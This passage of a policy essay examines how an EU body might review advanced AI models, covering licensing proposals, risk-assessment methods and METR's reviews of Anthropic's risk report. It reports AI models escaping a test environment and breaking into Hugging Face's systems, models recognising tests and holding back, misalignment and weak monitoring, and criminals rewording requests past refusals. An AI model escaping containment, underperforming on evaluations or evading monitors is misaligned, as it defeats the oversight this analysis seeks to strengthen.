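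The closest thing to a trigger for review is an alert system for risks to life and health. If a hospital in Portugal reported that an attacker had used the new model against it, the agency would warn authorities in the other Member States, who could then look for similar attacks. But the agency would have no right to examine the model. Stahl and colleagues list access to the technical details of algorithms among the possible advantages of a new regulator, but none of the 13 functions includes a power to demand it. They wanted a body with "mainly soft law powers", whose advice and guidance would not bind anyone.

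Even so, the agency would have been stronger than the board the Commission proposed. The Commission planned five full-time staff for the board, which had no alert system and no permanent seats for scientists or civil society.

### Foresight and investigation

An agency's powers should depend on its purpose. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) describes four purposes a European AI agency could have. A coordinator would align the work of national authorities. An analyser would collect data on AI and point out gaps in the rules. A developer would write policies to close those gaps, with enough political standing that decision-makers would probably adopt them. An investigator would check whether companies and public bodies obey the law.

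Stix suggests that an agency in the developer role could act as a foresight body for the AI Act. Its staff would track new technology, identify important developments and propose new types of AI system for the Act's high-risk list. The Commission and other expert groups would work with it on the changes. A trend in technology would therefore trigger the review, which could happen before any company had a product to sell. Stix would make the body independent of the Commission and the Member States, with a mandate that outlasts election cycles. That may be difficult. Stix notes that several governments have tried to appoint commissioners for future generations, and that most of these efforts soon failed.

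The foresight body would also need a wider remit to deal with the model in the hospital example, because that model's danger comes from a general ability rather than its intended use. The body would have to propose changes to the rules on systemic risk as well as to the list of high-risk systems.

The most important question for the investigator is access, because an investigator who relies on public information, or on what a company chooses to hand over, can do much less than one with a legal right to all internal documents and data. Stix leaves open whether the investigator should also be able to punish violations or should refer them to another institution. One of Stix's examples is an EU agency that inspects the private bodies that carry out conformity assessments, to make sure they are equally strict. Otherwise, a provider could look for the most lenient assessor.

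The roles can be combined. Stix points out that a body that writes the rules would understand particularly well what compliance looks like. But it might be slow to notice that its own rules were failing, which is a reason to have another body investigate. These choices matter early because institutions are hard to change once they exist. In 2021, Stix thought the EU might well have an AI agency within ten years.

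### Approval before sale

A licensing authority could forbid a release on its own, because the law would prohibit the product until the authority approved it. None of the bodies described so far could do this, except perhaps an investigator with the power to impose sanctions.

The usual model for proposed review bodies is the approval of medicines. A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU tests it in the laboratory and then, once it has permission, on people. It submits the results to the European Medicines Agency, whose scientific committee has up to 210 days to reach an opinion, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The Commission then makes the formal decision. After approval, authorities continue to collect reports of side effects and can restrict or withdraw the medicine.

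Legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose a similar system in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that regulators have relied too much on remedies after the event, even though many harms were foreseeable and the people affected often could not obtain redress. Under their scheme, a developer of high-risk AI would have to show that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable before anyone could use it. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, might have to prove that it does not reject women more often than equally qualified men, and that applicants can have errors corrected. Without sufficient evidence, the tool would remain unlawful. Malgieri and Pasquale see the AI Act as a first step towards this approach, but want the Act to cover more systems and make the justifications more transparent.

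The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, applied the idea to foundation models in *Safe Before Sale* (2023). It modelled its proposal on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), particularly the agency's regulation of the riskiest medical devices. The institute recommended that developers need approval before putting a model on the market, and that evaluations continue throughout the model's life. Regulators would examine the most important safety evidence themselves, with help from outside evaluators given controlled access to the model. Compulsory industry fees would help pay for the work. This scheme fits the hospital example better than a licence for high-risk uses, because the regulator would examine the model's abilities.

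The table compares these designs with the EU proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger and timing | What reviewers may see | What they may decide | Who appoints and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's 2017 agency | Continuous monitoring, no fixed trigger | Possibly a register of robots | Recommendations only | An EU agency with its own budget |
| Parliament's 2020 resolution | High-risk technology, with monitoring afterwards | Enough to assess compliance | Whether the technology complies | Member States designate the authorities |
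| European Parliament's 2023 AI Office | Large training runs and serious incidents, before and after release | Records of known runs and incident reports | Opinions and recommendations | National authorities control the board; the source of funds is open |
| Stahl and colleagues' agency | Risk alerts, mainly once systems are in use | What other authorities share | Opinions, guidance and warnings | Three EU institutions appoint the board; funding is open |
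| Stix's foresight body | New technology, before the law covers it | Mainly research and market data | Proposals for new high-risk categories | Independent of the Commission and governments; funding is open |
| Stix's investigator | A request, or its own initiative | Public data only, or all internal files | Findings, and possibly sanctions | Independent of governments; funding is open |
| Malgieri and Pasquale's licence | Every high-risk system, before use | The developer's proof | Whether anyone may use the system | A licensing authority |
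| *Safe Before Sale* | Foundation models, before release and throughout their life | The safety evidence and the model | Whether the model may go on sale | A public regulator, partly funded by industry fees |

### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison with the FDA in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define "approval regulation" as a system in which a government licence depends on a required minimum of experiments. They argue that a simple copy of this system would be poorly suited to the most advanced AI models.

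When a regulator approves a medicine, it approves a particular substance at a particular dose. An AI model is harder to define as a product, because its provider may update it every few weeks and a customer can train it further or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. If the regulator approves the hospital model as a chatbot, it is unclear whether the approval still applies once someone gives the model access to a network.

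Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. Drug trials can produce useful probabilities because the patients in the trial resemble those who will take the medicine later. If 3,000 patients take it and none has a particular side effect, the true rate is very probably below one in 1,000, since at that rate the chance of seeing no case would be about 5% (0.999 to the power of 3,000). Testers would learn little about the chance of an attack by sending the hospital model 3,000 requests for attack code, even if it refused them all, because criminals do not choose their requests at random. They reword them until one works, and can then share it with others.

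This also illustrates a third difference: the risks can spread. A medicine's side effects mainly harm the person who takes it, who has usually weighed them with a doctor, whereas the patients of an attacked hospital never agreed to any risk. Finally, responsibility for a model is divided, because one company may develop it, another adapt it and a third run it on its servers, whereas a medicine has a single approval holder who is responsible for it.

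Models can also be dangerous before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the case was hard to place under the AI Act because the Act generally exempts testing before release. An authority that only approved sales would have missed it too. Medicines law addresses the equivalent risk by requiring permission for human trials long before a company applies to sell the product. An AI licensing scheme closely modelled on medicines law would therefore need a check before testing, at least for tests in which a model could reach other people's computers.

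These arguments weigh more against a yes-or-no decision on each model than against review itself. Carpenter and Ezell expect governments to learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods, which could make approval more workable later. A review body with access to models but no licensing power could do some of that learning. If it found a serious danger in the meantime, another authority would need the power to act.

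### Delay, capture and entrenchment

Critics of licensing worry most about delay. A review as long as the one for medicines would take seven months, so a developer that finishes a new model every four months would have its next model ready before the authority had decided on the first. Delay can also make people less safe, for example when a provider must wait for approval to fix a flaw in its model. Medicines regulators avoid some of this delay by applying lighter requirements to minor changes to an approved product. An AI regulator could do the same, although a small change to a model can have unexpected effects.

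In the hospital example, a six-month wait costs €2 million per model and, on the more pessimistic estimate, prevents an expected loss of €50 million if the model is dangerous. If the review always catches the danger, licensing is worth the cost only when at least one model in 25 is that dangerous. Licensing every AI product would not be worth it, since most of them could never help anyone attack a hospital, but licensing only the few most capable models might be.

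The second objection is capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Stahl and colleagues warn that capture could seriously damage an AI agency, and that the agency could give the public false assurance. The danger is greater than in many other industries because AI companies employ a large share of the people who understand the most advanced models. The agency that Stahl and colleagues propose is also at risk, because it could draw its temporary experts from a partnership between public bodies and AI companies. However, a separate committee would give civil society a voice.

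Industry can also gain influence through funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends fees because they give a regulator money that governments cannot easily cut. But a regulator that depends on fees may hesitate to drive away the companies that pay them. The European Medicines Agency already gets most of its income from fees. Making fees compulsory and independent of the result, and having another body set the budget, would partly address this problem. Parliament's 2023 ban on commercial interests for board members would also help, but it did not apply to the advisory forum, where industry was meant to have seats.

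Licensing may also entrench large firms. Suppose a review costs the developer €5 million in staff time, computing and fees. This adds 0.5% to the cost of a €1 billion model, but 50% to the cost of a €10 million one. A smaller company is also less able to survive seven months without sales. Some leading AI companies have called for licensing. They may be sincere, but they would also benefit if it kept out new competitors.

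Lower fees for small companies would reduce the problem. The European Parliament's 2023 report proposed that fees for conformity assessment reflect a company's size and stage of development. Exempting small companies altogether would be unsafe, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on who made it. A trigger based on capability would spare most small developers as long as only expensive models have the dangerous abilities, but that may change if training becomes cheaper.

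The three objections apply less to a body that only monitors and reports. It does not delay sales, and companies have less reason to capture a body that cannot refuse them anything. However, its reports may have less effect.

### The international proposals of 2026

Several proposals in 2026 extended beyond the EU, since the leading companies are mostly American and a dangerous model can cause harm in any country. Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed it and the EU backed it, according to Uuk. The body's declared task is monitoring, which does not imply the power to stop a release or enter a laboratory. It would still need information from the companies, and most of the leading ones are subject to the US government, which opposes international regulation of AI. President Trump has called the existential risks of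 AI a "hoax". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, responded by promising to keep seeking an agreement.

Canada proposed a Technology Stability Board. Three non-profit organisations wrote an open letter asking the EU's heads of state and government to support it for AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among those who joined them. They also wanted the EU to gain the ability to check providers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

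The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board watches for dangers to the financial system, recommends standards and organises peer reviews among its members, but its decisions do not bind them. A technology board modelled on it could warn governments about a new ability in AI models and compare their responses, while each government would still decide for itself whether to restrict a model. This would make it easier for countries to join, but the board could do little about a country that ignored its advice.

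In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models enough for safety work to keep up. She warned of hacking on an unprecedented scale and of models that improve themselves, and said the heads of leading companies wanted to slow down work on such models. The measures she announced were much milder than her warning. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main laboratories on how Europe can support the industry's own efforts, and further work with partner countries on evaluation, verification and early warning. It mentions no new review body and no duty to slow down.

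*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who complained that the speech copied the language of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the speech's directness but said it lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also asked what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. Agreements among companies to slow down have a weakness, since any company that slows down loses ground to those that do not. A review body could help by checking whether all of them keep their promises, but it would need access during development.

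Von der Leyen had made a more definite proposal three years earlier, when she called in her 2023 speech for a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (ANSA, 2023). The climate panel assesses published research and has no power over governments or companies. Such a panel suits questions on which evidence builds up over years. It would be too slow to examine a model due for release next month, and much of the relevant evidence about AI is in company files rather than journals.

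In a debate on global AI governance on 22 October, members of the European Parliament broadly supported cooperation, including with China and the United States, but disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI at home, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). On 12 November, Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. It called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (*MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Such resolutions do not bind the Commission or the Member States.

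The nuclear model would add inspections to remote monitoring. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check whether a country has diverted nuclear material. The agency can report violations to the United Nations Security Council but cannot punish them itself. For AI, inspectors might visit the large data centres where companies train their models. Finished models would be much harder to track because, unlike uranium, they can be copied by anyone with access.

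The resolution also proposed a "European Parliament AI observatory", an administrative unit that would help parliamentary committees evaluate AI laws already in force and study the effects of AI on democracy. Parliament wanted it to be budget-neutral, so it would have no new money for laboratories or technical staff. It would not examine AI models, so it could not find out whether the one in the hospital example is dangerous.

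The bodies proposed in 2026 with the most government support would thus have few or no powers of their own. In the EU, they could still affect what other authorities may do, because the scientific assessment that *Pfizer* requires can draw on outside evidence, as it did with the Danish data. If an international body found that a model could break into hospital systems, the AI Office could use that finding when deciding whether to exercise its own powers, provided it assessed the evidence for itself.

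## How would a review body assess the risks of an AI system?

A review body could not examine every AI product on the EU market, so it would first need a way to choose which ones to review. It would then have to identify the possible harms, test the model and its safeguards, and estimate how likely and how serious the harms are. Someone would also have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and when to review the product again.

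### Choosing what to examine

The AI Act classifies the risk of AI systems mainly by their intended use. If a tool is on the Act's high-risk list, such as one that sorts job applications, its provider may exempt it from that category by judging that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Tools that profile people cannot be exempted this way.

Under the Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model meets this test once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications). Engineers can estimate the number of operations before training starts by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens in the training text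 (words or pieces of words), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeds the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask the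 Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

Computation is a convenient measure because the developer knows it before anyone has tested the model, but it is an imperfect guide to what the model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of computation had typically been too high and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

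These figures show how a threshold can go out of date. They do not show that the EU threshold misses any Claude model, because a model can use fewer than 10^26 operations and still exceed 10^25. If a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^25 operations today and better algorithms halve that number every year, then two years from now a developer could produce the same ability with 7.5 × 10^24 operations and fall outside the presumption. The Commission may adjust the threshold by delegated act, but lowering it would also bring in more harmless models. If the Commission had raised it to 10^26 to spare smaller companies, the presumption would no longer have covered most of the Claude models of 2026.

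The problem also affects international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that smaller, unmonitored centres might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply pointed out that Kaplan had written about most Claude models, not all, so the strongest may have used more computing power.

One alternative is to measure how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Researchers call the size of its errors the pretraining loss, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in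 using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability if only one was then trained on security exercises.

A review body would do better to use computation as a first filter and then look at test results, the number of users and the tools a model can control.

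### From a list of harms to a scenario

After choosing a model, the examiners need a list of what could go wrong. They could start with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they meet their duties. Under its Safety and Security chapter, the provider of a model with systemic risk identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable and reports to the AI Office. The provider must always consider the large-scale harms that the Commission names, such as cyber offence, and also look for others, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

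"Cyber offence" is too broad to test, so the Code directs providers to develop scenarios. *AI Risk Assessment*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, proposes a way to build them, borrowed from climate change research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change analyses the risk of a flood, for example, by looking at the water, who and what is in its path, and how easily it would harm them. Later researchers added existing protective measures as a fourth component. The table applies the four components to the hospital example and to a recruitment tool.

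| Component | The model in the hospital example | A recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: the source of harm | The model finds security flaws and writes code to exploit them. | The tool has learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men. |
| Exposure: who or what the hazard can reach | Hospitals with computers connected to the internet, and their patients | Everyone who applies through the tool |
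| Vulnerability: why they would suffer harm | Old software and no paper records to fall back on | Applicants with few other employers to turn to |
| Response: what already reduces the harm | Blocks on requests for attack code, and quick repairs | Human checks, and a right to challenge the decision |

Novelli and colleagues stress that these factors interact. Some add up, such as biased data and careless supervision. Others make each other worse, as when an applicant's age and poor health together leave her with far fewer options than either would alone. Factors can also set off a chain of effects. For example, an attack on one hospital might divert its ambulances to a second, which then has too few beds for its own patients. The analysis should also include the risks that a restriction would create.

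Novelli and colleagues, working from the 2023 draft of the AI Act, argue that it misjudges risks because it assigns them to broad areas of use. They propose that the same system could fall into different risk categories in different scenarios. A recruitment tool that suggests extra candidates to an experienced manager might then be subject to lighter requirements than one that rejects thousands of people automatically.

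Assessing risks scenario by scenario would be more accurate, but companies would find it harder to know their duties in advance, and they could choose the scenarios that suited them. It is also easier for a recruitment tool than for a general-purpose model, which has too many possible uses to list. For such a model, a review body would have to pick a few scenarios that represent many others. It should ask people outside the company to help. For example, a hospital's technicians know which of its machines still run on old software.

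### Testing the model and its safeguards

In the hospital scenario, the examiners test whether the model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in hospital software, and whether the provider's safeguards would stop a criminal from using it to do so. The AI Office has the power to evaluate models itself, but proportionality limits how demanding the tests may be.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply that limit. The paper came out of workshops at the AI Office, and several of its authors work there but wrote in a personal capacity. It starts from the rule that an EU measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

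A test is useful for assessing a risk only if its task is part of the risk scenario and its measurement is scientifically sound. It should resemble real conditions, so a test of hacking ability might include incomplete information and unreliable systems. It should also be able to detect improvement, which it cannot do if every model scores close to 0% or 100%.

A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes staff time, computing costs and any intrusion into the company's secrets or service. The examiners then ask whether the burden clearly outweighs the value of the information. They may consider the company's size and whether it caused its own difficulties. For example, a company that leaves one week for testing before a launch would have a weak complaint about a two-week test.

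Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three existing sets of hacking tests. HonestCyberEval gives the model code that contains a planted flaw. It is cheap to run, and a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against a real target, but success is only weak evidence that the model could attack one. BountyBench is closer to the work of security professionals and covers more stages of an attack, but examiners have to set up several connected systems. CyberGym contains the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and use the others only if the model did well or the result was unclear. The Code of Practice also provides for light tests first and more extensive ones if the results justify them.

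The precautionary principle affects when testing stops. Mougan and colleagues give considerable weight to continuing until examiners are adequately confident in their risk estimate. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable method for comparing the information a test provides with the burden it imposes, so the decision to stop remains partly a matter of judgment.

Starting with cheap tests saves money only if a model that fails them lacks the ability being tested. A model may also fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or because it recognised the test and held back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists among its limitations that the models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Before relying on a failed test, examiners should therefore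 make a serious effort to get the model to succeed.

Tests are now often too easy to show the limits of the most advanced models. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still concluded that the model probably could not carry out advanced research projects of several weeks fully and reliably by itself. It based this conclusion partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. Both are weaker evidence than a test the model had failed.

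Examiners should test safeguards separately, in the product that customers use. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Laboratory tests of the filters could have given excellent results throughout those months. If the provider lets people download the model, the examiners should also assume that some will remove its safeguards.

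### Estimating likelihood and severity

Examiners may know that a model can attack a hospital without knowing how often someone will use it to do so. The AI Act's definition of risk does not specify how to measure the probability and severity of harm or how to combine them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows how much a risk assessment depends on these choices.

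The examiners first have to decide whether to estimate the probability of harm from a single use of the system or from all its uses over a period. If one in ten million conversations with a chatbot leads to serious harm, and people have 50 million conversations with it in a year, the chance of at least one such harm that year is above 99%. Small harms can also accumulate, as when many social media posts each affect a user's mental health slightly.

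When accidents are rare, the same data can support very different estimates of their probability. If a type of AI system has been in use for eight years without a fatal accident, an examiner who uses only the observed frequency would put the annual probability of one at zero. Laplace's rule, a traditional formula for such cases, adds one imaginary year with an accident and one without, which gives 10%. A more cautious examiner might use the highest probability at which eight years without an accident would still have a 5% chance, which is about 31%.

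Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the interpretation that gives the lowest risk estimate. A provider allowed to count only observed accidents even has a reason to collect less data. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the method.

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to calculate the expected loss from each harm and add up the results. By this measure, a one in 100,000 chance of losing €10 billion is as bad as a 10% chance of losing €1 million, since the expected loss is €100,000 in both cases. Many people would worry more about the €10 billion, because a society can absorb frequent small losses more easily than a single disaster.

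Gasiola and colleagues therefore prefer to assess severity first. A regulator with limited resources would identify the worst harms and only then estimate their probability. They argue that the AI Act already works this way. For example, it prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely each use is to cause harm. Probability matters later, for instance when a provider argues that its recruitment tool poses no significant risk.

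Ranking severity above probability fits the AI Act's prohibitions well, although the Act's definition of risk does not do this. Examiners who organised a review this way could spend their whole budget on remote disasters, because people can always imagine a worse one. They would need a separate way to include harms that are individually small but very frequent.

### Harms without a common unit

Examiners can count the deaths, postponed operations and repair costs from the attack on a hospital. Harms to rights and democracy are harder to measure. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that the effect on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money.

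Courts sometimes award money for such harms. In *Bindl*, a case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to another country. The award compensated one person for one violation, so multiplying it by ten million users, which gives €4 billion, would not measure the effect on public debate of ten million people becoming afraid to speak freely.

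Measuring effects in money can also make a rights violation look beneficial. Suppose a recruitment tool saves employers €50 million a year and costs the women it unfairly rejects €20 million in wages. A single sum would show a gain of €30 million, but equality law does not let employers discriminate because they save more than the women lose. Fundamental rights exist partly to protect people from harmful measures even when a majority supports those measures or gains more from them than the people harmed lose.

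An AI system's effect on democracy is hard even to define. If a chatbot used false claims to change 10,000 people's votes, it could decide an election with a margin of 5,000 votes but not one with a margin of 500,000, although it would have deceived the same number of people in both. Examiners would also have to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, which is part of any election campaign.

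Many scholars suggest ranking such harms instead of pricing them. An examiner can often say that one interference with privacy is worse than another without giving either a value. The European courts make similar comparisons when they weigh one right against another. But ranks give only the order of harms, so multiplying them by probabilities can produce arbitrary results. For example, one system might have a 10% chance of a "very high" harm and another a 25% chance of a "medium" harm. If the four levels from low to very high count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the scores are 0.4 and 0.5, so the second system looks riskier. If the levels count as 1, 2, 4 and 8, as on some scholars' scales, the scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so the first looks riskier.

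A review body should therefore report harms to rights separately from financial and physical harms. It could describe how many people a system affects, how seriously, whether they can obtain a remedy and whether the same groups suffer repeatedly. The same difficulty arises in the fundamental rights impact assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out.

### Stating the uncertainty: METR's review of Anthropic

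A recent outside review of a leading AI company shows how much can remain uncertain after an assessment. Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 includes a part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic based this rating on a chain of claims. For example, it considered strong hidden capabilities unlikely, and thought it very unlikely that a model had severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all its behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, the company thought safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The rating therefore depends heavily on the misalignment being absent.

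Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this reasoning for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

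METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026. But its main reason, unlike the company's, was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It was less confident in the safeguards and in the training meant to give the models the right aims. Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

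The reason for a risk rating matters as much as the rating itself. If the risk is low because of good safeguards, a more capable model may still be safe behind them. But if it is low only because the model is too weak to do much damage, the rating no longer applies once the company trains a stronger one. METR's tests of Mythos 5, one of the main models in Anthropic's report, had already failed to establish the limits of what it could do.

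METR had much greater access for two further assessments, which it published on 5 November. They covered a different danger, that AI systems might speed up AI research until people could no longer control it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

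The public could check little of this for itself. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that important evidence was missing. It also said that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

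A public review body could face the same conflict between secrecy and openness. Under *Pfizer*, a court needs to see the scientific grounds for a restriction, so officials who relied on secret evidence would at least have to show it to the judges. The body would also need stronger rights than METR had in October. A company should be able to correct errors and protect its secrets, but a regulator can hardly let it veto the findings.

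### When a review is worth its cost

An invented example can show how much a legislator should pay to reduce uncertainty. Suppose an AI model could cause €10 billion of harm. One group of experts puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 5%, and the legislator considers each group equally likely to be right. Banning the model would prevent all the harm but cost €400 million in lost benefits.

The expected harm is €10 million if the first group is right and €500 million if the second is. The average is €255 million, so without further information a ban costs more than it saves, and the legislator should allow the model.

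Suppose that a review before release could establish with certainty which group's probability is right, though not whether the harm will happen. The legislator would allow the model if the probability were 0.1%, at an expected cost of €10 million, and ban it if the probability were 5%, at a cost of €400 million. The average of these costs is €205 million, compared with €255 million without the review, so the review would be worth €50 million. If it costs €45 million, including the cost of delay, society gains €5 million on average.

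That margin is narrow. The table shows how the value of a perfect review changes when one figure changes and the others stay the same. The amounts exclude the €45 million cost of the review.

| Change | Best choice without a review | Expected cost without a review | Expected cost with a review | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allow | €255 million | €205 million | €50 million |
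| The ban costs €200 million | Ban | €200 million | €105 million | €95 million |
| The ban costs €600 million | Allow | €255 million | €255 million | Nothing |
| The 5% estimate has only a 30% chance of being right | Allow | €157 million | €127 million | €30 million |
| A safeguard costing €60 million would prevent 80% of the harm | Require the safeguard | €111 million | €85 million | €26 million |

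If a ban costs €600 million, the review is worthless because the legislator would allow the model whatever the result. A €45 million review is worth its price only if the ban costs between €100 million and €410 million. The last row, perhaps the most useful for policy, shows that a cheap safeguard can be better than both a ban and a long investigation, even when nobody knows how large the risk is.

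Real reviews are also sometimes wrong. If this one judges a dangerous model safe, or the reverse, in 10% of cases, its value falls from €50 million to €25.5 million, which is less than it costs. To be worth €45 million, it could be wrong in only about 2% of cases, and few tests of AI models could reliably be that accurate today.

The legislator could also let the company sell the model during the review. If a tenth of the danger falls within that period and a later withdrawal still costs €400 million, a perfect review is worth €25 million. The review might cost only €20 million, however, because the company would not lose any sales to delay. The average gain would again be €5 million, but the public would face some risk during the review.

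### Deciding what is acceptable

Under EU law, the decision does not depend on this calculation alone, partly because authorities may give health more weight than money. Expected harm also does not account for who suffers it. The €400 million might consist of small losses to many customers, while the €10 billion might include the deaths of patients who never used the model.

The calculation also gives judges too little information to review the decision. The legislator assumed that both groups of experts were equally likely to be right. Under *Pfizer*, officials would have to explain the science behind the 5% estimate, and under *BASF Agro* they would have to examine the effects of acting and of not acting. A calculation like this can help them examine those effects, as long as they state its assumptions.

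Even if everyone accepted the figures, a ban that costs €400 million to prevent an expected €255 million of harm would not automatically be unlawful. As Mougan and colleagues describe the balancing test, the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. Here the burden is about 1.6 times the benefit, and lawyers could dispute whether that is enough to fail the test. Novelli and colleagues compare the AI Act's risk levels to a British safety rule under which companies must keep reducing a risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the improvement. That rule tolerates some excess cost, though its place in EU law is disputed. The €60 million safeguard would be a greater problem for the ban, because the ban is not necessary if the legislator would accept the fifth of the harm that the safeguard leaves.

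Under the Code of Practice, the provider is the first to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. It defines risk tiers in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must not proceed as planned, but it can add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict access, or keep the model off the market.

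A company that sets its own limits can also change them. Anthropic's August report describes revisions to two of the company's thresholds, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute about an earlier revision of the same policy. Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had given up its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

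Some flexibility in the threshold is reasonable, since one that seemed sensible two years ago may turn out to be based on the wrong measure. But the company gains from a lenient threshold while others bear much of the risk. A review body should therefore record the threshold before it sees the test results and publish its reasons if it changes the threshold later. The decision to accept the remaining risk is still political.

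### When to look again

An assessment describes a model at one moment, so the examiners should state when the assessment will expire. The Code of Practice requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter tests at other points. Providers choose what triggers the lighter tests, such as a date, a certain amount of training computation, or access to new users or tools. They must update their report to the AI Office if they have reason to believe that their grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must normally update it at least every six months.

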